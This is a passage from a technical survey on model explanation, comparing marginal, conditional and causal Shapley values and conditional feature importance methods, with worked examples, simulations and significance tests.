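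Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain why the Shapley axioms do not prevent the problem. The null-player axiom concerns the value function, and $X_2$ changes the conditional value function from 0 to 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi propose another requirement, called Dummy, that a feature must score zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Conditional Shapley values fail it. They trained a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the other seven had nonzero conditional scores. An auditor checking whether a model ignored a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

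Their examples also show a problem with their estimation method, which computes conditional averages from the training rows that match the known values exactly. If a row shares no feature values with any other row, any one feature identifies it, and all the features get equal scores. A little random noise in the data is enough to cause this. Accepting close matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

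### Redundant copies and proxies

Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider two features, $A$ and $B$, and then add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. Knowing $C$ is the same as knowing $B$, so in the six possible orders $A$ joins first a third of the time and otherwise joins when $B$'s information is already available. The scores are

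$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac23\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big],$$

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac13\big[v(B) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(AB) - v(A)\big].$$

Without the copy, all the weights are one half. In the earlier house example, knowing the number of rooms ($A$) was worth $50,000, knowing the floor area ($B$) $60,000, and knowing both $70,000. The Shapley values were 30 for rooms and 40 for area, in thousands. If the dataset also lists the area in square feet, the formulas give

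$$\phi_A = \frac{50}{3} + \frac{2 \times 10}{3} = 23.3, \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \frac{60}{3} + \frac{20}{6} = 23.3.$$

All three features now have the same score. The score for rooms has fallen by 6.7 and the combined score of the two area columns has risen by the same amount, although the prediction for the house is unchanged.

The same arithmetic affects fairness audits. Suppose $B$ is a sensitive characteristic and $C$ is a permitted feature that always matches it. An audit that scores only $A$ and $B$ gives $B$ a score of 40, while an audit of the same predictions that also includes $C$ gives $B$ 23.3. Marginal scores do not change when an analyst adds a copy that the model ignores, because the copy never affects the value function.

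Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for the same behaviour. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 participants in a US health survey, from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they also scored body mass index, which the model did not use, its conditional Shapley values were not zero and the other features became relatively less important. A lender might exclude ethnicity from a model that still depends on it through correlated features. A conditional score for ethnicity could reveal this dependence, whereas a score of zero would be misleading. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis could reveal it too.

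### Predictions for impossible inputs

The main argument for conditional draws is that marginal draws create impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues attribute this argument to Frye and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar argument by Aas, Jullum and Løland, who warned that highly correlated features can get implausibly large scores. The tax-rate score of $448,000 for an $8,800 house is one example of this.

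Kumar and colleagues describe a model with the features $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known, $X_3$ can take only one value, but drawing it from its marginal distribution nearly always gives a different one. The resulting row is unlike any in the training data, yet the model's prediction for it affects the explanation of a real row.

Marginal scores can also differ between models that make identical predictions on real data. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies with mean 0, and that both equal 1:

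| Model | Marginal scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ | Conditional scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A researcher studying the data has no reason to prefer one row of the table. But someone maintaining the third model would want to know about its coefficients of 3 and −2, because a fault in one of the two columns would produce large errors.

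Marginal scores are also easy to manipulate because they depend on impossible inputs. Slack and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, built models that discriminated on real rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows generated by KernelSHAP, a common program for marginal Shapley values. KernelSHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

Impossible inputs are sometimes acceptable. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers. Such rows may not matter to an analyst who only wants to reconstruct a model's decision boundary, and a regulator may even want to know how a model behaves on them. The paper recommends conditional draws for explaining a whole system, where it would be unfair to penalise a model for extrapolating badly to data far from its training set.

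*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also mentions a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but allows only realistic combinations of values. The original objection still applies. If $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ and equals 1, the only realistic value of $X_1$ is also 1, so $X_2$ gets credit in a model that ignores it.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Marginal Shapley values are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses. Conditional Shapley values are "true to the data" because they spread credit over features that carry the same information. They support each claim with an experiment.

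The experiment on explaining a model used loans from LendingClub, a lending website. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

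This outcome was almost guaranteed because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features. Setting feature $j$ to its mean therefore lowers them by exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, its marginal Shapley value. The experiment also assumes that applicants can change one feature and keep the rest fixed, but paying off a credit card changes several at once, such as total debt and monthly payments. To advise applicants, a lender would need to know how changes in one feature affect the others, which neither version of the Shapley value takes into account.

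Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. A lasso trained on these data tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include some of the 40. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking them by marginal scores.

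A further experiment weakens the case for conditional draws. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated features together, and found that marginal scores then also spread credit across correlated genes. Researchers who want to learn about the data can therefore change the model and keep the marginal value function, which is simpler. Conditional scores also do not separate causes from correlates. They favoured the right genes in the lasso experiment because the lasso had dropped some causes, but the same mechanism gives credit to genes that are merely correlated with a cause.

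The distinction between model and data therefore settles only part of the dispute. It explains why an unused feature can reasonably score 0 for one purpose and 0.45 for another. But both kinds of score still have problems, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between them a "catch-22". Marginal scores depend on predictions for impossible inputs, which may be irrelevant to the real prediction a user wants explained, and conditional scores depend on which copies and proxies the analyst includes.

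One response is to report both. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. A simple split would use the marginal score as the model part and the conditional score minus the marginal score as the dependence part. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, $X_2$ then gets 0 from the model and 0.45 from dependence, while $X_1$ gets 1 from the model and −0.45 from dependence.

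### How far rankings move in practice

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) measured how much the choice between marginal and conditional distributions changes the ranking of features on real data. Oh trained random forests on six datasets and explained 20 predictions for each, scoring each feature by the average change in the prediction after replacing its value and keeping the others. Marginal replacements came from random training rows, and conditional ones from the 20, 50 or 200 nearest training rows.

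The table compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and the average overlap between their top three features.

| Dataset | τ, 20 neighbours | τ, 200 neighbours | Top-3 overlap, 20 neighbours | Top-3 overlap, 200 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Wine quality | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
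| Adult income | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Medical insurance | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A τ of 0.47 means about 27% of feature pairs change order, and a τ of 0.82 means about 9% do. The rankings changed most for strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data and the acidity measurements in the wine data. They changed less with 200 neighbours because a larger neighbourhood is more like the whole dataset. In the insurance data, 200 rows are almost a fifth of the training set.

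These numbers are only a rough guide to Shapley values. Oh's score covers only the case in which all the other features are known, while a Shapley value averages over every coalition. Oh also chose neighbours using only the two features most correlated with the feature under study, so the replacements can still be inconsistent with the rest of the row. Some of the movement is probably sampling noise. In a separate test, Oh ranked pairs of features repeatedly with fresh background rows, and τ between the repeats was 0.86. Oh keeps marginal sampling as the default but recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

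### Using a causal graph

A third approach uses the direction of cause and effect between features. If floor area influences the number of rooms, for example, learning the area should change how many rooms the analyst expects, and the area might deserve credit for that effect.

Frye, Rowat and Feige's asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. They need only a partial ordering of the features. Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values average over all orders and change the value function to $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. Janzing and colleagues use the same formula, but they apply *do* to the inputs of a program, so setting some inputs does not affect the others. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, so setting a feature affects its effects but not its causes.

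For the model $f(x) = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9, the scores at (1, 1) depend on the source of the correlation:

| Source of the correlation | Asymmetric scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ | Causal scores of $X_1$, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |

If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, asymmetric scores use only the order in which $X_2$ joins first, where it adds 0.9. Causal scores also include the opposite order, in which $X_2$ adds nothing. If a hidden variable causes both, neither feature has to come first, so the asymmetric scores equal the conditional ones. In that case, setting $X_2$ would not change $X_1$, so the causal scores equal the marginal ones.

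*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) applies asymmetric Shapley values to survival after colorectal cancer. Genes ($G$) influence disease state ($D$), so they come before it, while other variables such as age ($C$) can come anywhere. The permitted orders are $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$, each with weight 1/3. Disease state is therefore added after the genes alone with weight 1/3, and after both the genes and the other variables with weight 2/3. In a simulation with four features, the genes were half as important as another feature under ordinary Shapley values and twice as important under asymmetric ones. The method needs conditional draws because, with marginal draws, a feature's contribution in a linear model is the same in every order, so restricting the orders would change nothing.

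Asymmetric values give a redundant copy a score of zero if it is known to be an effect of the original. Kumar and colleagues write that this solves the problem of redundant copies and leaves the other scores unchanged, but the other scores can change when the permitted orders have equal weights. In the house example, the orders that place the area before its copy are rooms–area–copy, area–rooms–copy and area–copy–rooms. In these orders, rooms add 50, 10 and 10, and the area adds 20, 60 and 60. Including the copy therefore lowers the score for rooms from 30 to 23.3 and raises the score for the area from 40 to 46.7. Causal Shapley values avoid this if the model uses only the original, because setting the copy changes neither the area nor the prediction.

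Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal SHAP* that causal Shapley values require a complete causal graph, but *Rational Shapley Values* computes them from a partial ordering. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. Asymmetric values never credit a cause for what it adds when its effects are already known, which matters if cause and effect interact in the model. Sun and colleagues also write that causal values reverse cause and effect. That description fits conditional draws better, since setting an effect with *do* leaves its cause unchanged. Their method forms coalitions of the graph's arrows instead of its features.

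**Causal SHAP** estimates the graph from data. The PC algorithm removes the connection between two variables when a statistical test finds them conditionally independent, then directs as many of the remaining connections as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each causal effect. Causal SHAP samples unknown features conditional on their causes in the graph, multiplies each feature's score by its share of the total causal effect on the target, and rescales the scores to match the prediction. It assumes that no hidden variable influences the data.

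Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on simulated data in which smoking and stress cause both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking. Coffee scored 0, against 1.95 with KernelSHAP. Causal SHAP gives no credit to a feature without a causal path to the target, so coffee would score 0 even if the trained model used it. For smoking and stress, the paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 3.92 for KernelSHAP, but these are sums of squared errors. The root mean squared errors calculated from the paper's table are 0.09 and 1.40. On two medical datasets, the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. For colorectal cancer, the ranking quality (area under the curve) was 0.627 ± 0.019, against 0.626 ± 0.015 for KernelSHAP.

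**Causal integrated gradients**, proposed in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), avoids coalitions. Ordinary integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual values and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. The causal version also credits a feature for the changes it causes in other features. It needs a differentiable model, a directed graph without cycles, and a second model that predicts each feature from its causes. In the example where $X_2$ causes $X_1$, it gives 0.1 to $X_1$ and 0.9 to $X_2$, the same as asymmetric Shapley values, so it fails the Dummy requirement by design.

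On simulated data, the method of Michiels and colleagues ranked the features without causes of their own almost perfectly in line with their true causal effects. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes. Both methods were given the true equations linking the features, which a real user would not have. Michiels and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blood cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. Their method ranked the regulatory genes that respond to interferon higher than ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did, and its enrichment score was two to three times as large. The two older methods were better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells.

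All of these methods depend on the graph, and data alone often cannot determine it. With only two features, a correlation of 0.9 fits every row of the table of causes above equally well, and the PC algorithm cannot determine a direction. When Michiels and colleagues altered the graph to test the effect of errors, adding false connections did almost no harm, but removing or reversing true ones made the scores worse.

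## Replacing one feature with draws from its conditional distribution

The hard part of estimating CFI is producing realistic replacement values for the feature under study. Given a trained model and a set of test rows, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a second model, the sampler, that describes how $X_j$ varies given the other features. The target plays no part in this step.
2. For each test row, draw a new value of $X_j$ from the sampler and keep the row's other values.
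3. Run the original model on both versions of the row, and subtract the error on the real version from the error on the altered one.
4. Average the differences over all test rows, and preferably over several draws per row.

The analyst trains the original model only once, but most methods need a separate sampler for each feature. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue that these samplers can often be simple. For example, predicting a disease from 100 blood measurements may take a complex model, while predicting one measurement from the other 99 may take only a linear regression. Training the sampler doesn't require diagnoses, so it can also use unlabelled data.

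### Shuffling among similar rows

One way to get realistic values is to shuffle a feature only among similar rows, for example by swapping the floor areas of two five-room houses. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses the forest itself to find such rows. Each tree has already cut the data at certain values of the other features. The method extends every cut across the whole dataset to form a grid, then shuffles $X_j$ only among the out-of-bag rows in the same cell. For example, if a tree cuts the number of rooms at 2.5 and 6.5, floor areas move only within three groups: houses with one or two rooms, with three to six, and with seven or more. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over all trees. In their experiments, Strobl and colleagues built the grid only from features whose correlation with $X_j$ was at least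 0.2.

Strobl and colleagues tested the method on a linear model with twelve normal features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were uncorrelated and had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Shuffling within the grid gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ about the same scores as $X_5$ and $X_6$, which they counted as a success because the coefficients have the same size. The scores of $X_3$ and $X_4$ were still too high, though less so than with ordinary shuffling.

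By the definition of CFI, however, $X_1$ and $X_5$ should have very different scores. The three features correlated with $X_1$ explain 86.8% of its variance, so for the best predictor its CFI is $2 \times 5^2 \times 0.132 = 6.6$, against 50 for $X_5$. Their nearly equal scores suggest that the cells were too wide to hold the other features fixed. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, later found the opposite pattern with the same method. When each split could choose among three or eight features, the strong uncorrelated features scored higher than the strong correlated ones, though scores varied a lot between runs. They wrote that this did not match the model that generated the data, but it is what the definition of CFI predicts. Their trees were larger, which makes the grid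 finer.

The correlation threshold of 0.2 also affects the score, because features below it do not enter the grid. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) turned a threshold of this kind into a setting that moves the score between conditional and marginal importance.

Molnar and colleagues extended shuffling within groups to any kind of model. They train a decision tree to predict $X_j$ from the other features and shuffle $X_j$ within its leaves. The method assumes that $X_j$ hardly depends on the other features within a leaf. Small leaves make this more plausible but contain few values to exchange, while large leaves retain some of the dependence. In one simulation by Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025, *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*), this method failed to correct the inflated scores that ordinary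 shuffling gave to correlated features.

### Predicting the feature and shuffling the errors

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) splits each value of $X_j$ into a part predicted from the other features and a residual, then shuffles only the residuals. The table shows this for the four houses from the first section, using a linear regression to predict floor area from the number of rooms. Areas are in square metres.

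| House | Rooms | Floor area | Predicted area | Residual | Shuffled residual | New area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 33 |
| B | 3 | 70 | 77 | −7 | 8 | 85 |
| C | 5 | 120 | 128 | −8 | −7 | 121 |
| D | 8 | 210 | 204 | 6 | −8 | 196 |

Ordinary shuffling gave house C, with its five rooms, an area of 35 square metres. Here it gets 121.

The method assumes that

$$X_j = \nu_j(X_{-j}) + \varepsilon_j,$$

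where $\nu_j(X_{-j})$ is the average of $X_j$ given the other features and the noise $\varepsilon_j$ is independent of them. Under this assumption, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the replacements approach the true conditional distribution as the regression improves. Jointly normal features satisfy the assumption, but Du and colleagues call it restrictive in general.

Floor areas probably violate this assumption, because large houses vary more in size than small ones. A residual of −30 square metres is ordinary for an eight-room house, but if the shuffle assigns it to house A, the new area is −3 square metres. A categorical feature, such as the type of heating, has no residual to shuffle. As an alternative, Chamma and colleagues predict $X_j$ with a random forest and draw the replacement from the values in the same leaves. This is close to Molnar's method and has the same trade-off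 over leaf size.

### Normal distributions and knockoffs

If all the features are jointly normal, the conditional distribution has an exact formula. Given the other features, $X_j$ is normal with mean

$$\mu_j + \Sigma_{j,-j}\Sigma_{-j,-j}^{-1}(x_{-j} - \mu_{-j})$$

and a variance that is the same in every row. Here $\mu$ contains the averages of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariances. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the mean $0.9x_2$ and variance 0.19 used earlier. This sampler is fast and needs only averages and covariances, but it cannot handle categories, skewed features or curved relationships. With 50 features, the analyst must estimate 1,225 covariances, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues write that errors in these estimates make normal samplers perform poorly in practice. In their own simulations, where the features were truly normal, the normal sampler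 did very well.

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made without looking at the target. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, replace $X_j$ with its knockoff and test whether the error rises. They call the rise the conditional predictive impact.

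The condition guarantees that a knockoff fits the row's other features, but it is stricter than CFI needs, since CFI replaces only one feature at a time. It also allows a knockoff to depend on the original value, which changes the score. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, equicorrelated knockoffs, a standard recipe, give $X_1$ a score of 0.40 instead of 0.38. Chamma and colleagues warn that even small errors in generating knockoffs can cause large errors in the results. Blesch and colleagues note that a single set of knockoffs can also give unstable scores. Generating many sets takes a lot of computation.

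### Adversarial random forests for mixed data

Blesch and colleagues use a generative model, the adversarial random forest, that handles numbers and categories together. It learns the joint distribution of the features in repeated rounds:

1. Shuffle every column separately, which produces synthetic rows with no dependence between features.
2. Train a random forest to tell the real rows from the synthetic ones. To succeed, its trees must split the data where the features depend on one another.
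3. Generate new synthetic rows by sampling each feature separately within the leaves, and train a new forest to tell these from the real rows.
4. Stop when the forest's accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing.

At that point the features should be almost independent within each leaf. The joint distribution is then a weighted mixture of leaves, in which each feature has its own simple distribution. To draw $X_j$ for a particular row, the algorithm reweights the leaves by how well they fit the row's known values:

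$$\hat p(x_j \mid x_C) = \sum_l \pi'_l\, \hat p_{lj}(x_j), \qquad \pi'_l = \pi_l\,\frac{\hat p_l(x_C)}{\hat p(x_C)}.$$

Here $x_C$ contains the known values, $\pi_l$ is the share of real rows in leaf $l$, $\hat p_{lj}$ is the distribution of $X_j$ in that leaf, and $\hat p_l(x_C)$ is the probability of the known values there. Suppose a forest had only two leaves. The first contains 60% of the houses, and 10% of those have five rooms. The second contains the other 40%, and 40% of those have five rooms. For a five-room house, the products $\pi_l \hat p_l(x_C)$ are 0.06 and 0.16, so the new weights are 27% and 73%. The algorithm picks a leaf with these probabilities and draws a floor area from that leaf's distribution.

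One fitted forest can provide draws for any feature, given any set of the others. Blesch and colleagues used this on hourly bicycle rental data to see which features overlap with temperature. Temperature's importance fell sharply when they conditioned on the season alone, and further when they added the hour of day.

They simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 rows, each with ten correlated normal features, and tested whether the importance scores differed from zero at the 5% level. With at least 20 rows per leaf, the test wrongly flagged irrelevant features as important 5% of the time. Its power, the share of relevant features it detects, rose with effect size to 100% for neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, and for linear models when the true relationship was linear. Smaller leaves reduced power and put the false-positive rate slightly below 5%, because the replacements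 hardly differed from the original values. Larger leaves increased power but put the false-positive rate slightly above 5%.

A second simulation mixed two Gaussian features with two categorical ones that had ten levels each. One feature of each type was relevant given the others. Over 500 runs with a random forest as the predictive model, the method performed about as well as sequential knockoffs, which are designed for mixed data. Both had good power and mostly kept false positives near 5%. Gaussian knockoffs applied to categories coded as zeros and ones detected the relevant categorical feature only in very large samples. Averaging 20 draws per row instead of using one gave more power and steadier false-positive rates, especially in small samples.

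### Correct averages from incorrect local scores

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, measure conditional importance for single rows. Their score is the average squared difference between the prediction for the real row and the predictions for rows with conditional replacements, so it does not use the target. It has two parts:

$$\mathrm{LUCID}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j})\big] + \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde X_j, x_{-j})]\big)^2.$$

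The variance, which Wang and colleagues call dispersion, measures how much the prediction varies over plausible values of the feature. The squared distance, called displacement, measures how unusual the actual prediction is compared with the predictions at those values. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $f(x) = x_1$, the plausible values of $X_1$ at the point (1, 1) have mean 0.9 and variance 0.19, so dispersion is 0.19, displacement is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and their sum is 0.20. Displacement alone is a local version of LOCO, so LOCO would give 0.01 at this point. Averaged over all rows, each part is 0.19, and their sum is the CFI of 0.38.

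Wang and colleagues use a simple case to show how shuffled residuals can go wrong locally. Let $X_2$ be standard normal, let the model be $f(x) = x_1$, and let

$$X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2 \sim N(0, x_2^2).$$

The average of $X_1$ is 0 whatever the value of $X_2$, but its spread grows with the size of $X_2$. A regression that predicts $X_1$ perfectly on average always predicts 0, so the residuals are just the values of $X_1$. Pooled over all rows, they have a variance of 1. The true local score is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, but shuffled residuals give $x_1^2 + 1$:

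| Row ($x_1$, $x_2$) | True local score | Score with pooled residuals |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 18 | 10 |
| Average over all rows | 2 | 2 |

The averages agree because $X_2^2$ has an average of 1, so an analyst who looks only at the global score would miss the error. The agreement also depends on the model. With $f(x) = x_1x_2$, the true average is 6 and pooled residuals give 4, because the model's output is most sensitive to $X_1$ in the rows where the spread of $X_1$ is largest.

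To avoid this problem, Wang and colleagues estimate the whole conditional distribution of each feature with DR-BART, a Bayesian method based on sums of decision trees. They compared it with other samplers in five simulations where they could calculate the true local scores. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated scores for $X_1$. The subgroup column uses Molnar's method, and the residual column uses an earlier method from Fisher and colleagues.

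| Simulation | DR-BART | Adversarial forest | Subgroups | Pooled residuals | Ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a jump, independent features | 0.022 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.590 | 0.008 |
| Correlated normal features | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 4.431 |
| Spread depends on $X_2$ | 0.449 | 0.454 | 1.173 | 2.685 | 2.065 |
| Interactions | 0.401 | 1.298 | 83.329 | 1.809 | 83.135 |
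| Extreme tail | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.036 | 0.849 | 0.269 |

No sampler is best in every setting. Ordinary shuffling is correct when the features are independent, and DR-BART does not improve on it there. When the spread depends on $X_2$, any method that uses the same replacement distribution for every row has an error of at least 2, and ordinary shuffling comes close to this limit. In the simulation with interactions, subgroups did no better than ordinary shuffling, probably because a decision tree chooses one split at a time and can miss a dependence that appears only when two features are considered together.

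Adversarial forests matched DR-BART in two of the simulations, but their errors rose sharply when Wang and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 noise features. An adversarial forest has to learn the joint distribution of all the features, including the noise, while DR-BART estimates only the distribution of $X_1$ given the others.

DR-BART also provides an interval for each local score. In four of the simulations, between 91.7% and 98.4% of the 90% intervals contained the true value. Where the spread depended on $X_2$, slightly fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value, mainly because of sparse data in the tails.

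On hourly bicycle rentals, the local scores showed patterns that are lost in a global score. The importance of the hour peaked during the morning and evening commutes on working days, but mostly not on other days. When Wang and colleagues replaced temperature, humidity and season together, the joint score during the day was much larger than the sum of the three separate scores, because each feature can be partly predicted from the others.

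### When a good sampler or a good model is enough

The estimated CFI of a feature that adds nothing to the others is rarely exactly zero, because errors in the trained model and in the sampler can both make it positive. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the estimate still approaches zero if either the sampler approaches the true conditional distribution or the model learns to ignore the feature. Statisticians call this property double robustness.

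A linear example shows how the errors combine. Let $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, with a correlation of 0.9 between $X_1$ and the irrelevant $X_2$. Suppose the trained model is $0.91x_1 + 0.1x_2$, so its weight on $X_2$ is wrong by $a = 0.1$. Suppose the sampler predicts $X_2$ as $0.8x_1$ instead of $0.9x_1$, so its slope is wrong by $b = 0.1$, and then adds shuffled residuals. The score of $X_2$ is

$$2a^2b^2 = 0.0002.$$

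The score is zero if either $a$ or $b$ is zero. Ordinary shuffling of $X_2$ gives 0.016, about 80 times this score. LOCO gives −0.0019 even if the refitted model is perfect, because the full model has a small error, $0.19a^2$, that the refitted model does not.

In a linear model, errors such as $a$ and $b$ typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training rows, so $a^2b^2$ shrinks like $1/n^2$ and $a^2$ like $1/n$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, with normal features, the error of CFI shrinks at the first rate and that of LOCO at the second.

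The difference is similar for more complex models. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated 50 correlated features and a target with interactions, then trained a combination of random forests, boosted trees and other models. For irrelevant features, the methods that refit the model gave more variable scores than CFI did. LOCO compares two separately trained models, whose errors do not cancel.

Double robustness applies only to irrelevant features. For a relevant one, a poor sampler still gives a score of the wrong size. The guarantee for models that learn to ignore irrelevant features may also not apply, because an accurate model can still use them. In the earlier simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model with excellent accuracy contained the cancelling terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, so only a good sampler prevents a false positive.

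### Testing whether a score is zero

A test of CFI or LOCO checks whether the feature and the target are conditionally independent given the other features. If an analyst tests 50 irrelevant features at the 5% level, a valid test should flag two or three of them.

Ordinary permutation importance is not a valid test. Chamma and colleagues show that when a linear model gives a little weight to an irrelevant but correlated feature, that feature's permutation importance does not approach zero as the test set grows. In the earlier example, the model $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$ gave the irrelevant $X_2$ a score of 0.45, and more test rows would only make that estimate more precise.

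They compared ordinary and conditional shuffling, using a neural network for each, on 300 rows with 100 features in ten correlated blocks. The two methods ranked the relevant features almost equally well. As the correlation within blocks rose from 0 to 0.8, ordinary shuffling exceeded the 5% target for false positives, while conditional shuffling stayed at 5%. In a wider comparison with 1,000 rows and 50 features, LOCO and the knockoff test of Watson and Wright also controlled false positives but had poor power. The forest method of Strobl and colleagues had good power but did not control false positives consistently.

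On data from 8,357 UK Biobank volunteers, ordinary shuffling identified 66 brain measures as important for predicting age. Conditional shuffling excluded 16 of them. Nobody knows which of the 16 are irrelevant, so the result shows only that the conditional test is stricter.

A t-test divides the average rise in error by its standard error and compares the result with a normal curve. This works for a relevant feature but can fail for an irrelevant one. As the model improves, it relies less on an irrelevant feature, so the rise in error shrinks towards zero in every row and its variance vanishes. For LOCO in a linear model, the remaining bias and the standard error both shrink like $1/n$, so the bias never becomes negligible relative to the standard error, and the ratio need not follow the normal curve.

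Chamma and colleagues treated their ratio as normally distributed, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this ignores the vanishing variance. In Chamma's and Blesch's simulations, tests based on the normal distribution still had about the right false-positive rate. One likely reason is that CFI's bias shrinks faster than its standard error, at least in linear models. Another is that a model trained on a few hundred rows still relies a little on every feature.

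Several corrections are available:

- **Separate test rows for each model.** Williamson and colleagues evaluate the full and the reduced model on different rows, so the variance cannot vanish. In the linear simulation of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, with 100 features, this method lost power and was the only one to exceed the 5% target.
- **A wider interval.** Verdinelli and Wasserman add a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ to the interval. This is safe but cautious. Because CFI converges faster, Reyero Lobo and colleagues can use a smaller term, and their test had the greatest power in the same simulation.
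- **A rank test.** The Wilcoxon test compares the two errors in each row and uses only the signs and the ranking of the differences, so it does not need a normal curve.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the rank test's false-positive rate is at most $\alpha + d_{TV}$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). At the 5% level, a distance of 0.02 allows at most 7% false positives. On breast cancer data with an irrelevant artificial feature added, the rank test found some relevant features and still controlled false positives on the artificial one, while a test with a wider interval found no relevant features.

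### Semi-knockoffs

The rank test needs rows that the model has not seen in training. Otherwise the model fits the real values better than the replacements, even for irrelevant features. Holding back rows is costly in small samples, because both the model and the test then have less data. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid the split by never using the real value. They compare two replacements for each value of $X_j$:

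- One replacement is a prediction of $X_j$ from the other features, plus a shuffled residual.
- The other is a prediction of $X_j$ from the other features and the target, plus a shuffled residual.

If $X_j$ is irrelevant, the target does not help to predict it, so the two replacements have the same distribution. The model is then equally likely to make the larger error with either one, even if it trained on the same rows. If $X_j$ is relevant, the target improves the second prediction, so the model's error tends to be smaller with the second replacement. A Wilcoxon test on the paired errors gives the p-value.

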